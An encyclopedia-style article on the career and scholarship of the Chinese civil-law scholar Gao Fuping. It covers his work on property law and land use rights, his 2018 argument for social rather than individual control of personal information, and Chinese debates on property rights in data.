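# Gao Fuping's career in property law and data law

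## Education, university posts and advisory work

Gao Fuping (高富平) is a Chinese scholar of civil law who joined East China University of Political Science and Law (ECUPL) in Shanghai in 1998 and has written on property, electronic commerce and data. He trained as a property lawyer and began working on data through electronic commerce in the early 2000s, when he led a research project on treating information as property.

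The fullest account of Gao's career is *Fuping Gao*, an undated profile on the website of Primerus, an international network of law firms. The latest year in it is 2018, so the posts it lists as current are probably those he held at about that time. Two other documents support parts of the profile. In the author's note to *个人信息保护* ("Protection of personal information"), his 2018 article in the *Chinese Journal of Law*, Gao describes himself as a professor at ECUPL and director of its Data Law Research Center. In his *简历* (curriculum vitae), Shi Xiaoxiang 侍孝祥 lists several projects he worked on with Gao, first as a master's student and later as a colleague.

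### Property law and Chinese land

Gao received his doctorate in civil and commercial law in 1998 from the China University of Political Science and Law, where, according to Primerus, he was a protégé of the well-known jurist Jiang Ping. The People's Republic had no general statute on property rights at the time, and work on drafting one began that year. A team under Liang Huixing at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences finished a proposal in October 1999, and a second team, under Wang Liming at Renmin University, finished another at the end of 2000. By the end of 2001, the legislature's drafting office had drawn on both proposals to prepare a consultation text. At a conference in Nanning in 2004, Jiang argued that the law should lay down basic principles for protecting citizens' private property.

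The first volume of Gao's treatise *物权法原论* (roughly, "Fundamentals of Property Law") came out in 2001, during the drafting. Its subject is the property right, which lets its holder control a thing directly and exclude anyone who interferes with it, whereas a contract right lets its holder demand performance from one particular person. Chang Peng'ao 常鹏翱 (2012), in *债权与物权在规范体系中的关联* ("The links between contract rights and property rights"), calls them the two pillars of property in civil law.

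The difference between a contractual right and a property right matters when a sale goes wrong. Suppose a woman has paid for a plot, but before the deal is complete the seller transfers it to a third person who knows nothing about her. If she has only a contract, she can sue the seller for breaking it, but the third person promised her nothing and will normally keep the plot. If she already holds a property right, she can assert it against the third person.

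Such a right binds strangers, so they need a way to find out about it. Article 208 of the current Civil Code therefore requires registration for rights in land and buildings, and delivery for the transfer of movable goods (Xuancheng city government, *中华人民共和国民法典(物权编)*, 2021).

In practice the two kinds of right often interact, and most of Chang's article is about how. A contract of sale prepares for a transfer of ownership. An easement, such as a right of way across a neighbour's field, is a property right, but it can give the neighbour a contractual claim to payment.

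This body of law matters most to ordinary people in China when it applies to land, which private holders never own. The state owns urban land, and village collectives own most rural land. People and companies hold a usufructuary right, a property right to use and profit from something that another owns. A family that buys a flat in Shanghai owns the flat but has only a fixed-term right to use the ground under it.

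In their article-by-article commentary in Japanese, *中国物権法条文釈義（６）*, Nishimura 西村 and Zhou 周 (2010) explain Article 135 of the property law that China eventually passed. Under this article, someone with a right to use construction land may possess state-owned land, use it, profit from it, and put up buildings and other structures on it. "Construction land" includes land for housing, factories, mines, roads, tourist sites and military installations.

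Before the statute, the rules on such land were mainly in two strongly administrative laws, and it was unclear whether the user had a property right or what that right included. The drafters argued over whether to make it a separate usufructuary right, and then over what to call it. "Land use right" was too broad because it would also have covered farmland. The traditional term, superficies (the right to build on another's land), did not fit a right that might cover only the space above or below a plot.

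The larger problem behind the quarrel over names was that a market needs land that people can buy, sell and mortgage, and the Chinese state was not going to sell its land. Yin Fei 尹飞 (2006), in *时代需求与物权法之回应* ("The needs of the times and the response of property law"), argued that the solution was to strengthen the main use rights until they resembled ownership and could be traded on the market in its place. Yin wanted this for building land, farmland under contract and rural house plots. Because so many people were moving to the cities, Yin also wanted rural land rights to be freely transferable.

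The legislature passed the Property Law on 16 March 2007, and it took effect that October. The text held by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, *Property Law of the People's Republic of China (Chinese Text)* (CECC, 2007), has a separate part on usufructuary rights, with chapters on contracted farmland, construction land, house plots and easements. When the Civil Code replaced the Property Law, it kept those chapters and added one on the right of residence, which lets a person live in a home that someone else owns. Fang Shaokun 房绍坤 (2020), in *民法典用益物权规范的修正与创设* ("Amendment and creation of the Civil Code's rules on usufructuary rights"), judges most of the other changes to be matters of wording and takes this as a sign that the 2007 rules had worked. The Code also addressed the practical issue of the charge for renewing the land right under a home when its term runs out.

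Chinese property lawyers of Gao's generation spent their early careers working on a market in rights to use land that none of the traders owned. This unusual training is relevant to a resource like data, which several parties may want to use and nobody clearly owns.

### From e-commerce to information

Gao's next field, at least by title, was intellectual property. Primerus lists him as dean of ECUPL's Intellectual Property Institute from 2004 to 2014. *2025年华东政法大学知识产权学院“与名师面对面”夏令营招生简章*, a recruitment notice from the institute reposted by the forum user 保研资讯小站长 (2025), dates the institute's founding to November 2003 and describes it as the first in China to admit undergraduates in the subject, in 2004. The institute opened master's and doctoral programmes in 2008, which would fall in the middle of Gao's term.

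Gao's research while he was dean was wide-ranging. Shi studied for his master's degree under Gao from 2003 to 2006, and his curriculum vitae records some of this work. Gao was leading a project on turning information into property (信息财产化), and in 2004 Shi published a translated paper for it called "Information property: the theme of the information society". The two also ran a study for Shanghai's Administration for Industry and Commerce, the city's market regulator, on how companies manage "contract credit", meaning their reliability in keeping contracts. The study led to a training manual. Shi's thesis was on the assignment of contractual claims, with the securitisation of intellectual property as its example. Like much of Gao's later work, it applied classical civil law to an intangible asset.

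In 2007 Shi and Gao led another project and wrote its report. The project covered law and policy for "informatisation", the official Chinese term for the spread of information technology through the economy and government. In May of that year ECUPL and the Queensland University of Technology, where Shi had gone for his doctorate, held a forum in Shanghai on the law of the digital content industry. Sydney University Press (2008) published the papers the following March as *Copyright Law, Digital Content and the Internet in the Asia-Pacific*, which Gao edited with Brian Fitzgerald, Damien O'Brien and Shi.

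Gao also wrote the third chapter, which shows his thinking before he turned to data. In *A Legal Framework for the Development of the Content Industry* (2008), he starts from the government's plan to build up a digital content industry and asks what kind of law it would need. He divides the online distribution of cultural products into a part governed by private law, chiefly copyright and contract, and a part governed by public law, meaning state regulation. A licence between a music label and a website would belong to the first part, for instance, and a government permit to run the website to the second. Gao concludes that the industry needs both a "copyright order" and a "regulatory order", and he does not expect it to be easy to combine them well. This was a notable position for a property lawyer, who might have been expected to rely mainly on clear private rights. Gao gave regulation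 equal standing, and ten years later he gave the leading role in protecting personal information to law made for society as a whole.

By the time of the profile, Gao also directed ECUPL's E-Commerce Law Research Institute, and he was deputy head and secretary general of the China E-Commerce Association's committee on policy and law. He still worked in his first subject, property law, as director of the Property Law Research Institute. Primerus also lists him as an "executive director" of two national bodies, one for civil law and one for internet and information law. The English title is probably misleading. In Chinese learned societies it usually translates 常务理事, a seat on the standing council, and does not mean that the person runs the organisation.

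According to his Primerus profile, Gao went to the United States as a Fulbright senior visiting scholar, under the American government's academic exchange programme, though the profile gives neither the year nor the host university. He took part in the Shuguang ("Dawn") Project, a Shanghai scheme for promising academics, and the city named him a model teacher and a "leading talent". He also receives a special allowance that the State Council, China's cabinet, grants to experts it considers outstanding. The profile credits him with more than 20 books and 100 academic papers.

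### The national project on information transactions

In 2013 Gao won a major project grant from the National Social Science Fund, the main state funder of social research in China, for "Research on the legal system for information services and information transactions" (信息服务与信息交易法律制度研究, no. 13&ZD178). The project links his earlier work to his later work. Gao was its chief expert, the fund's term for the person responsible for the whole project, and colleagues led its parts. Shi, who had returned to ECUPL in 2010, led the part on the law of distributing information and information products over networks.

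The title covers two ways of making money from information. A company can keep the information and sell a service based on it, as a credit agency does when it answers a lender's query, or it can sell the information itself. The second is harder for a civil lawyer. Selling a car transfers ownership of the car, but a seller of information still has it afterwards, and many other people may have it too, so it is unclear what the buyer has acquired or against whom the buyer could defend it. This again raises the question of property rights and contract rights, but without a physical object.

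Much of the information that companies want to trade is about people, which brings in a different body of law. In a 2018 article, Gao argues that society, through law, should set the limits on using personal information, rather than leaving the decision to each individual. The article's opening note lists the grant and describes the article as an interim result of the project. His best-documented argument about privacy therefore came out of research on the information trade, which helps to explain why he treats personal information as something that circulates and has uses, as well as something that can hurt the person it describes.

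### Advice to government and companies

In 2016, according to Primerus, Gao also became director of the Big Data Policy Law Research Center at the National Engineering Laboratory for Big Data Flow and Transaction Technology. Judging by their names, the laboratory works on technology for moving data between organisations and selling it, and Gao's centre dealt with the related policy and law.

The rest of his advisory work appears only in the profile, which lists clients and subjects but no results. The most prominent item is a study of privacy and data protection in the age of big data, which he carried out at the direct request of the "State Cyberspace Office", evidently the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The request shows that the regulator wanted his opinion, but the profile does not say whether the regulator followed it.

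Gao advised Shanghai's municipal government on big-data policy and did research on big data for its economic and information technology committee. He also worked for the city's Administration for Industry and Commerce, which had sponsored the contract-credit study years before. He advised the Shanghai Data Exchange Corp., a company set up for trading in data, and the Shanghai Shenkang Medical Management Center, which the profile groups with the city's "big data institutions". Medical records must be among the most useful and most sensitive data a city has, so Shenkang would have faced in practice the conflict that Gao was writing about.

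According to his Primerus profile, Gao's corporate clients included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the three largest Chinese internet companies of the period, as well as Microsoft, Intel, eBay's Chinese business and General Motors. He was also an independent director of a listed company, which the profile does not name.

In 2018 Gao joined the Shanghai law firm Watson & Band as a senior partner. He kept his university post and is described in the profile as a part-time lawyer. This is normal in China, where the law allows legal academics to practise part-time.

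Gao's advisory work matters when reading his 2018 article, which argues against requiring individual consent for every collection of personal information, because several of the companies he advised depend on collecting it. The article's opening note lists his university posts and the state grant but mentions no corporate work. One of the few civil cases the article cites on the point, in a footnote, is a suit that an internet user named Zhu Ye brought against Baidu over its use of cookies to target advertising. Baidu lost at first and won on appeal.

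However, Gao's interest in the circulation of information could have come from his earlier research rather than from clients. He had been studying information as property since about 2004, long before the big-data centre or the law firm. Primerus gives no dates for the company work, so its information does not show whether Baidu was paying him for advice before he wrote the article, at the time, or only afterwards.

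## The 2018 article against individual control of personal information

Gao criticises the consent rule in his 2018 *Chinese Journal of Law* article, "Protection of personal information: from individual control to social control". Under this rule, an organisation may collect or use personal information only if the person agrees. The rule rests on individual control theory, the view that each person should decide how others use information about them. Gao's alternative, which he calls social control theory, is that society should set the limits.

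### The consent rule and its penalties

The rule entered Chinese legislation in stages. In December 2012 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress declared that the state protects electronic information that identifies citizens or concerns their privacy. The 2013 revision of the consumer protection law required businesses to obtain consumers' consent and tell them why, how and how widely their information would be used. The Cybersecurity Law, in force from June 2017, put the same duties on network operators.

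Gao gives two examples of the penalties. In July 2015 Shanghai's market regulator fined Bingheng, a financial information company, 500,000 yuan for unlawfully collecting and using consumers' information. In June 2017 the central bank's Ningbo branch fined the local branch of Minsheng Bank 530,000 yuan for looking up personal information without consent. Lack of consent could also help establish a crime. But it was still unsettled whether the same conduct was a civil wrong, and someone who sued for damages over it might lose, because the Supreme People's Court had tied civil liability to publishing private information online and causing harm.

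According to Gao, Chinese legislators had misread foreign law. He calls China the only country in the world whose legislation made consent a general condition for collecting and using personal information. He supports this with a footnote on the United States, which had no such statute, and Europe, where consent is one of several legal grounds. The footnote is good evidence that China had departed from the two systems in which the theory arose, but weak evidence for a claim about every country.

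### Dignity in Europe and liberty in America

The European version of individual control theory starts from human dignity. Convention 108 of 1981, a Council of Europe treaty on the automatic processing of personal data, builds on the right to respect for private and family life. According to Gao, its drafters feared that automated systems would treat people as objects and make decisions about them without hearing their views. European data laws therefore let people refuse, with some exceptions, to be bound by decisions based only on automated processing. If people should govern themselves, and their personal data are an extension of them, it seems to follow that they should govern their data.

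A German case shows the limits of this reasoning. A law of 1982 provided for a national census that would collect details including people's occupations and homes. Opponents challenged it, and on 15 December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court found parts of it unconstitutional and recognised a right to "informational self-determination". The court also said that the right was not absolute, because people live in a community and even information about their private affairs reflects social life and does not belong to them alone.

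The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 takes a similar approach. Consent is only one of its six legal grounds for processing personal data. Its chapter on individual rights includes the rights to see, correct and erase data about oneself, but Gao points out that it does not list consent as a right.

In the United States, privacy was first understood as freedom from interference, which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described in 1890 as a right to be let alone. In 1967, as computers were coming into use, Alan Westin redefined privacy as the claim of individuals, groups and institutions to decide when, how and how much others learn about them.

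American law gave this idea limited force. Control over information competes with the constitutional protection of speech, and a person who sues must usually show harm. In one case that Gao cites, a bank lost tapes containing customer information in transit, and the court rejected the customers' class action because the harm they feared was hypothetical. Federal finance and health statutes provide for consent or an opt-out only in certain situations. Bills for a general consumer privacy law failed in 2011 and 2015.

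Later that year, Ding Xiaodong 丁晓东 (2018) read foreign law in much the same way in *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路* ("Private-law protection of personal information: difficulties and ways out"). Ding holds that foreign legislation does not give people a right in their information that is enforceable against all third parties, as a property right would be.

This history supports Gao's criticism of the Chinese statutes better than it supports his own theory. Europeans and Americans have rights over their information, and courts weigh those rights against others. A legislator could copy that arrangement without giving up individual control altogether.

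### Information that points to a person

Gao's positive argument begins with the uses of personal information. This information can show who a person is or what the person is like. A lender wants to know whether an applicant can repay, and an employer wants to know whether a candidate is honest. Online, a company can learn a user's habits from browsing records without learning the user's name, and Gao counts this as identification too.

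He then argues that information does not belong to a person just because it refers to them. Its meaning connects it to the person, but that connection gives them no power over the record itself. He gives the example of a record of buying slimming cream, which concerns the buyer but does not come under the buyer's control as a result.

Even names fit this account. Chinese law lets people choose and use their own names and stop impostors from using them, but a man called Wang Wei cannot stop parents from giving their son the same name.

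Gao, who had run an intellectual property institute for ten years, also draws on intellectual property law. An inventor who obtains a patent must publish how the invention works, and receives a monopoly only on its commercial use. Copyright covers the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. A company with a trade secret can act against someone who obtained it improperly, but its right ends when the secret gets out. Since none of these rights gives control over information itself, Gao sees no good reason to make an exception for personal information.

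The comparisons are not equally strong. Many people can share a name, but a dated record of one customer's purchase describes only that customer. Patent and copyright law leave information free so that others can learn from it and build on it, but the public benefit of knowing who bought slimming cream is less obvious. Trade secrets are a closer match, and the law does protect their holders against improper acquisition and disclosure.

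Gao is more convincing about the interests of other people. Anyone who deals with others must give up some anonymity, and Gao thinks the public has a "right to identify" (识别权) such people. He cites the American legal scholar Richard Posner, who argued in 1978 that people want privacy partly so that they can misrepresent themselves, and that others have a legitimate interest in discovering the truth. A borrower who could erase a record of unpaid debts, for example, would pass the risk on to the next lender. The argument works well for banks and employers, but it is weaker for advertisers guessing what a stranger might buy.

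Gao also makes a practical argument. Individual control theory took legal form in the 1970s and 1980s, when people mostly gave their details to a known office or company. Now networks and sensors record most of the information, and people often do not know what has been collected or who has it. The collector may not know what the data will be useful for, and so cannot state a specific purpose when asking for consent. In Gao's view, requiring fresh consent for every new purpose will stifle large-scale data analysis, while accepting blanket consent makes consent a formality that mainly protects the company from liability.

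### What social control would require

Under social control theory, personal information is a common resource of society. Gao would reverse the consent rule by letting organisations use personal information by default and requiring consent only in exceptional cases. The exceptions would depend on how sensitive the information is and how risky the particular use is. His examples include private life, finances, genetic information and contact details. He would also be cautious about giving people a right to have data deleted or moved to another company.

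Gao would shift the main responsibility for protection from individuals to society. He points to the GDPR, which has two chapters on supervisory authorities and provides for heavy fines. He also wants the law to focus on how organisations use information and much less on how they collect it, unless any use at all would endanger the person.

Gao explains the change using a distinction that Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced into American legal scholarship in the early 1970s. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to use a thing must first get the owner's permission. Under a liability rule, they may use it without permission but must pay for the harm they cause. The consent rule works like a property rule, and Gao prefers the liability rule for personal information.

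A liability rule works poorly when people cannot prove harm, and the American cases in Gao's article show how hard harm is to prove. Much would therefore depend on the regulator, but Gao does not design one for China. He says that social control needs a complex set of legal rules and leaves most of them for later.

Gao predicted that social control would be adopted first in the United States, where judges could accept new theories case by case. He expected the EU to find it hard to change course because it had just written individual control into the GDPR. But he urged China to lead, since it had only a few scattered provisions and could start from what he called a blank sheet of paper.

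### *Zhu Ye v. Baidu*

According to Caixin's *Views* (2015), targeted advertising became an issue in China only when Zhu Ye, a woman from Nanjing, sued Baidu over it in 2013. Baidu, one of the companies Gao advised, used cookies. These are small files that a website stores in a browser to recognise it later.

Zhu Ye typed terms such as "weight loss", "abortion" and "breast implants" into Baidu's search engine. She then saw advertisements on the same subjects on other websites and had a notary record them. Markings on the advertisements linked them to Baidu's advertising business. She said the experience had frightened and distressed her, and she sued for invasion of privacy, according to Hogan Lovells' *Chinese Appellate Court Provides Guidance for Lawful Use of Cookies*.

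The first court ruled in her favour and, as The Nanjinger reported, ordered Baidu to apologise and pay compensation. According to Gao's summary, the court held that Baidu had collected her information without express consent and that, even if implied consent were sufficient, Baidu had not done enough to alert her.

The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court reversed the decision on 6 May 2015. It accepted that a record of someone's online activity is a private matter, but held that this record was not "personal information" because the cookies identified only a browser. Baidu could not tell who was using it or whether several people shared it. The court found no real harm and no publication, since the advertisements appeared only in Zhu Ye's own browser, and thought she benefited from seeing advertisements that matched her interests.

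According to Hogan Lovells, the judges also thought that Baidu had given her a choice. Its privacy policy described the cookies and offered two ways to turn them off. The link to the policy was small, inconspicuously coloured and at the bottom of the home page, but the court considered it easy enough to find on such a plain page. The court relied on a non-binding national standard that allows implied consent for general personal information and has separate requirements for sensitive information.

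Under individual control theory, Zhu Ye has the stronger case. Her searches were her own affair, so it was for her to decide whether Baidu could use them to sell advertising. On a strict view, she did not make that decision by failing to click on a small link.

Gao's principles do not clearly favour Baidu, although social control theory might seem to. He counts a profile without a name as identification, so he could not easily accept that the cookie data were not personal information. The result would then depend on sensitivity and risk. The general permission to use information would probably cover a search about weight loss, but a search about abortion concerns private life, one of the areas in which he would still require consent.

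Gao cites the case, without analyzing it this way, to show how little support civil judgments gave to treating missing consent as a wrong. The appeal court kept the consent rule but accepted a weaker form of consent.

### Whether public character defeats a right

Zhu Zhen 朱振 (2022), a legal theorist at Jilin University, responds to Gao by name in *捍卫权利模式* ("Defending the rights model"). Zhu Zhen agrees with Gao that personal information has a public side, that people cannot deal with each other anonymously, and that full individual control is no longer practical online, but disputes Gao's conclusion. In Zhu Zhen's view, it depends on the assumption that a right to personal information would have to be absolute and exclusive. Europe and the United States both recognise the public side of information and still protect individuals through limited rights.

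The public interest can also support a right. Everyone benefits from a society that protects privacy, just as they do from free speech and a productive data industry. These benefits conflict, and Zhu Zhen thinks Gao's theory accounts for only some of them.

Both scholars draw on the American political scientist Priscilla Regan, who argues that privacy has value for society as well as for individuals. Gao concludes from her work that society should set the level of protection. Zhu Zhen takes up her comparison of personal information to a shared resource, such as a fishery, that overuse can ruin. If companies collect and trade too much information, people stop trusting them and the information becomes less reliable. On this view, individual rights help preserve the resource.

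Zhu Zhen is right that public character alone does not rule out an individual right. The owner of a protected historic building may not demolish it, because the public has an interest in it, but is still the owner. Public character does rule out exclusive control, which is Gao's main target. The two also have similar views on legislation, since Zhu Zhen thinks a data protection law should consist mainly of duties and prohibitions.

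They differ most when no existing duty covers a case. Zhu Zhen relies on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who imagined a world much like ours in which nobody has rights. People there may treat each other well, but nobody can demand good treatment as their due. Zhu Zhen argues that people without a right have to wait for legislators to write a rule and for officials to enforce it, while people with a right can make a claim themselves, and a court can derive a new duty from it. Zhu Ye was in a similar position to people without a right, because China had no specific rules on cookies when she sued.

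Zhou Hanhua 周汉华 (2020), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes a different case for a right. *个人信息保护的法律定位* ("The legal position of personal information protection") proposes a new right of control in public law, separate from the older private-law right to privacy. The article criticizes the draft Civil Code and cites Gao only in a footnote, so it is not a direct reply to him, but it bears on two of his main arguments.

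One of Gao's arguments is that people need to identify each other. Zhou would apply the right over personal information only against organisations that process it by automatic means. Someone who meets a stranger and decides that he is boastful has gained information about him, but no sensible law would require the stranger's consent. Zhou's limit would leave ordinary social life outside the law and answer much of Gao's concern about a "right to identify". Banks and advertising networks would still have to follow the rules.

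The other argument is that individuals are too weak to protect themselves. Zhou agrees that people faced with complicated data processing tend to click "agree" every time, and that too many procedures raise costs and slow the flow of data. But a right in public law does not leave enforcement to individuals. Zhu Ye lost partly because harm could not be proved, whereas a regulator could act whenever an organisation broke its duties, with or without such proof. The right would also bind state bodies.

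Zhou does not settle how far consent should extend, and calls this the hardest question in dividing up the right of control. Zhou's version still keeps the most persuasive part of Gao's proposal, strong public enforcement, without giving up the individual's claim. Gao is not known to have published a reply to either Zhou or Zhu Zhen.

### The Personal Information Protection Law

China adopted its first comprehensive statute on personal information on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. Article 13 ended the rule Gao had criticised, under which consent was the only general ground for processing. Ning Yuan 宁园 (2022) explains in *"个人信息已公开"作为合法处理事由的法理基础和规则适用* ("Already public personal information as a lawful ground for processing") that Article 13 lists five situations in which an organisation does not need consent, followed by a catch-all provision. One of the five covers information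 that is already public. Another now extends to staff management, as Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2021) note in *聚光灯下的新篇章* ("A new chapter in the spotlight").

However, the statute did not adopt Gao's proposal to make use of information generally permissible and consent the exception. Cheng Xiao 程啸 (2021), in *论个人信息处理中的个人同意* ("On individual consent in the processing of personal information"), states the rule that processing without consent is unlawful unless the law provides otherwise. By adding exceptions to the consent rule, the legislature brought China closer to the European model, which already had a list of alternative grounds. No direct evidence links the change to Gao's article, and he acknowledges that other scholars had criticised universal consent before him.

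The law also has a stricter consent rule for sensitive information, which Yang Weiqin 杨惟钦 (2024) analyses in *敏感个人信息告知同意规则的制度逻辑、规范解释与补强* ("The notice and consent rule for sensitive personal information"). Gao, too, had wanted to keep consent for such information. But the law gives people rights to know about and decide on the processing of their information, and to correct, delete and transfer it. Wang Qinghua 汪庆华 (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释* ("A systematic interpretation of the right to personal information"), sees these as a new right in public law, which is close to Zhou's proposal.

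The law also makes the appeal court's reasoning in Zhu Ye's case harder to defend. It defines personal information as all kinds of information "related to" an identified or identifiable person. Wang Liming 王利明, whose team wrote one of the early drafts of the property law, explains in *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用* ("Highlights and application of the Personal Information Protection Law") that the definition is broad because much online information can affect people greatly without directly revealing a name or address. A record of searches in one browser could well meet this definition, though a court would still have to decide whether the browser's user was identifiable.

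Government bodies do not need consent to process personal information when their statutory duties require it. Zhao Hong 赵宏 (2022) warns in *告知同意在政府履职行为中的适用与限制* ("Notice and consent in the performance of government duties") that people then lose most of their control, so limits on the purpose and extent of collection matter more. The same problem would arise under social control theory, because the state both sets the rules and collects large amounts of data.

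Chinese scholars still disagree about how to read the statute. Mei Xiaying 梅夏英 (2022), in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护* ("Controlling social risk or protecting individual interests"), wants courts and officials to treat it as a way to control risks to society as well as protect individuals, which is close to Gao's view. Zhang Xiang 张翔 (2022), in *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成* ("A constitutional justification of the right to personal information"), shares Gao's doubts about individual dominion over information but defends a constitutional right that protects the free development of personality.

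The consent rule still has critics. Zheng Xiaojian 郑晓剑 and Zheng Hairong 郑海蓉 (2025), in *论个人信息保护中同意规则的弱化适用* ("On the weakened application of the consent rule"), argue that consent should not be the general test of lawful processing. In their scheme, a company that has a person's consent must still show that its use of the information is legitimate and necessary, so that the person, as the weaker party, does not bear all the consequences of clicking "agree".

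## Rights in data and the question of AI training data

The Personal Information Protection Law protects the people whom data describes, but it does not settle what rights a company has in a large body of data it holds, or what rights another company gets when it pays for a copy. Gao had worked on this problem since his project on information as property, and he developed an answer in two articles in the *Peking University Law Journal*, in 2019 and 2023. He wants the law to protect the work of processing data and passing it on, without giving anyone exclusive control over the data.

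### Why data fits ordinary property badly

When someone copies a company's data, the company still has the data and may lose only the advantage of being the sole holder. Ownership of land and goods keeps people from interfering with each other's use, but many companies can use the same traffic data at once without using it up.

Copying also makes it hard to define what the right would apply to, whereas a plot of land stays in one place and has one entry in the register. *论作为法律关系的数据持有* ("On data holding as legal relationship", 2024) starts from the fact that a holder controls a particular copy. Sharing the data gives someone else control of another copy, and over time this creates a network of earlier and later holders who owe duties to each other.

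Several parties may also have a claim to the same record. When a passenger books a taxi by phone, the passenger and the driver both help generate the data, and the platform records it. Chinese scholars call the passenger and driver "data sources" and the platform a "data processor".

The Chinese government has pursued a national big-data strategy since 2015, and in that time has come to rank data as a factor of production alongside labour, land, capital and technology, as Zhou Hanhua (2023) recounts in *数据确权的误区* ("Misconceptions about establishing rights in data"). The legislature moved more slowly. Article 127 of the Civil Code, which repeats a 2017 provision, provides that the law protects data. But when Wang Liming (2023) published *数据何以确权* ("How to establish rights in data"), no national statute or regulation defined that protection.

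### The Data Twenty

In December 2022 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Data Twenty, a policy document of twenty measures on basic institutions for data. It divides data property into three rights, which are to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to market data products. This division avoids the need to decide who owns data. Different parties can have different rights, so a bus company could hold its passenger records while a software firm processed them and a third company sold the resulting forecasts.

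The document also promises data sources access to the data they helped to generate, or a copy of it, as Shen Weixing (2025) explains in *论数据来源者与数据处理者的权利义务关系* ("On the rights and duties of data sources and data processors"). Processors get reasonable protection for their control over data they lawfully hold.

The separation of three data rights is not set out in a statute. Ning Yuan (2023), in *从数据生产到数据流通* ("From data production to data circulation"), points out that it is meant to get data circulating and does not assign the rights in law. Someone still has to decide who initially controls the data and on what legal basis others may then use it.

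Shen (2023), in *Data Property Rights*, proposes doing this the way China did with land, by separating ownership of data from usufructuary rights in it. This appeals to civil lawyers because the courts already know how such rights work. But land needs a usufructuary right because only one family can live in a flat at a time, whereas many people can use the same data at once.

China's National Data Administration described the three rights in more detail in draft registration guidelines of April 2026, translated in National Law Review's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026). Under the draft, the right to hold covers data obtained lawfully. The right to use includes processing data to derive new data. The third right, which the translation calls "management", covers supplying data to others by transfer, licence or investment,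 or as security for a loan.

The most unusual provision allows different parties to hold the same right in the same data at once, without excluding each other. A land register could not record two strangers as each owning the whole of a plot. According to National Law Review, registration would not create a new enforceable right, but a company might use the certificate to put data on its balance sheet or borrow against it.

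### Gao's theory of circulation and holding

In *数据流通理论* ("A theory of data circulation", 2019), published three years before the Data Twenty, Gao proposed a way to trade data without anyone owning it. He starts from the premise that people use data to understand the world, but each organisation has only fragments of it. A hospital has a patient's treatment records, for example, while a pharmacy has a record of what the same patient bought. Gao argues that data has to circulate and be combined before big-data analysis and AI can get much from it.

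He describes this movement as licensing, in which the organisation that has the data keeps it and lets someone else use it. A licence can be one-to-one, as when an insurer pays a weather company for its storm records; one-to-many, as when a city publishes its bus timetables on the same terms for everyone; or mutual, as when two hospitals open their records to each other. In Gao's view, these three forms cover the ways society as a whole can use data.

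A licence needs someone with the power to grant it, and no Chinese statute specified who had that power. Gao argues that factual control of data gives the controller a de facto right to use it, which is enough for licensing to begin. He applies this to both personal and other data. He wants the law to recognise that controllers can grant licences, provide a test of whether their control and use are lawful, and set rules on liability.

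The first right therefore goes to whoever already has lawful control, so companies can start trading without tracing everyone who contributed to a dataset. But the rule favours large platforms, which already control a great deal of data, and it makes the test of lawfulness very important. A company that hacked into a rival's servers would clearly fail that test, but it is harder to decide whether one that copied a public website would.

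A de facto right also gives the holder little protection if a licensee passes a copy of the data to a third party, because the holder has no contract with that party. Gao's next article proposes something like a property right to fill this gap.

In *论数据持有者权* ("On the data holder's right", 2023), Gao argues that a data holder, someone with lawful factual control over a body of data, should have a new type of property right. In 2019 he had written of data "controllers", but by 2023 the Data Twenty had made "holding" the official term, and he used it too. He had also advised Shanghai's data exchange, whose business depended on companies having some legal security when they supplied data.

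Gao calls data a by-product of human social activity that becomes useful as people process it again and again. He rejects the traditional property model for data, though he made his name in property law and others were borrowing from the law of land. The right he proposes protects the interests in creating value by processing data and in circulating it, but not control for its own sake. It also leaves other lawful interests in the same data intact. For example, a shop could license its sales records, but its customers would keep their rights over information about them.

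The holder could process, use and license the data, but would have less power than an owner to forbid others from using it. If the right protects processing and circulation, the holder should be able to act against someone who takes the benefit of its processing or undercuts its licences, but not against someone who merely has the same data. Two companies that count cars at the same junction would both be holders, and neither could stop the other.

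Many of Gao's colleagues give the first right to the data producer. The editors of the *Chinese Journal of Law* noted that three papers in one 2023 issue agreed on this. In one of them, *数据产权的法律表达* ("The legal expression of data property rights"), Liu Wenjie justifies the right partly as a reward for labour. Gao also wrote about production, in *数据生产理论* ("A theory of data production", 2019). The producer and the first holder will often be the same company, so the difference matters more when data changes hands. A buyer's right then either derives from the producer's or rests on the buyer's own lawful control.

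### Property rights or compensation

Wang Liming thinks China needs a statute on property rights in data. Such rights would protect the labour that goes into data, encourage companies to produce more of it and make it easier to trade. Each existing law covers only part of the problem. A personal information law is little help to a company if someone copies its weather records. Zhang Anyi (2026) adds in *企业数据权独立成权的逻辑证成与制度设计* ("The justification and design of an independent right in enterprise data") that unfair competition law mainly regulates how competitors behave.

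In Wang Liming's scheme, data sources keep their earlier interests, and processors get a property right to hold, use, profit from and dispose of the data. If someone interferes, the processor can demand that they stop, remove the obstruction or eliminate the danger. These remedies resemble a landowner's and let the processor prevent a use as well as claim money for it.

Zhou Hanhua objects to this power. Zhou uses the distinction between property and liability rules that Gao had applied to personal information in 2018, and argues that only a liability rule, which requires compensation for harm but not permission, suits data. Chinese law already protects personal and company data more strongly than a liability rule would, so Zhou sees no practical point in adding a property right.

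Zhou also expects a property right to cause harm. Because several parties have interests in the same data, the law would have to divide it into a bundle of rights. This would create an anticommons, in which so many people can block the use of a resource that it goes to waste. If a medical dataset combined records from 500 clinics, for example, one refusal could hold up the whole project. Zhou would instead focus on a regulation to open up public data and on better rules for sharing the rest.

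Xiong Bingwan and He Juan (2023) reply to this kind of objection in *数据确权* ("Establishing rights in data"). They think critics exaggerate how much property rights hinder reuse. A court that forbids someone to copy data already assumes that someone else has a better claim to it, so regulating conduct does not avoid the question of rights. A property right also does not have to be ownership. Partners who know each other can negotiate special terms, but strangers save time and money by relying on a standard right whose content they already know.

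Like Wang Liming, Gao wants the law to recognise a property right so that holders can license data with confidence. Like Zhou, he does not want that right to secure exclusive control, and his 2019 article already called for liability rules to govern circulation. He answers the anticommons objection by arguing that the data holder's right exists to promote circulation. A holder who cannot object to others having the same data has fewer opportunities to block them.

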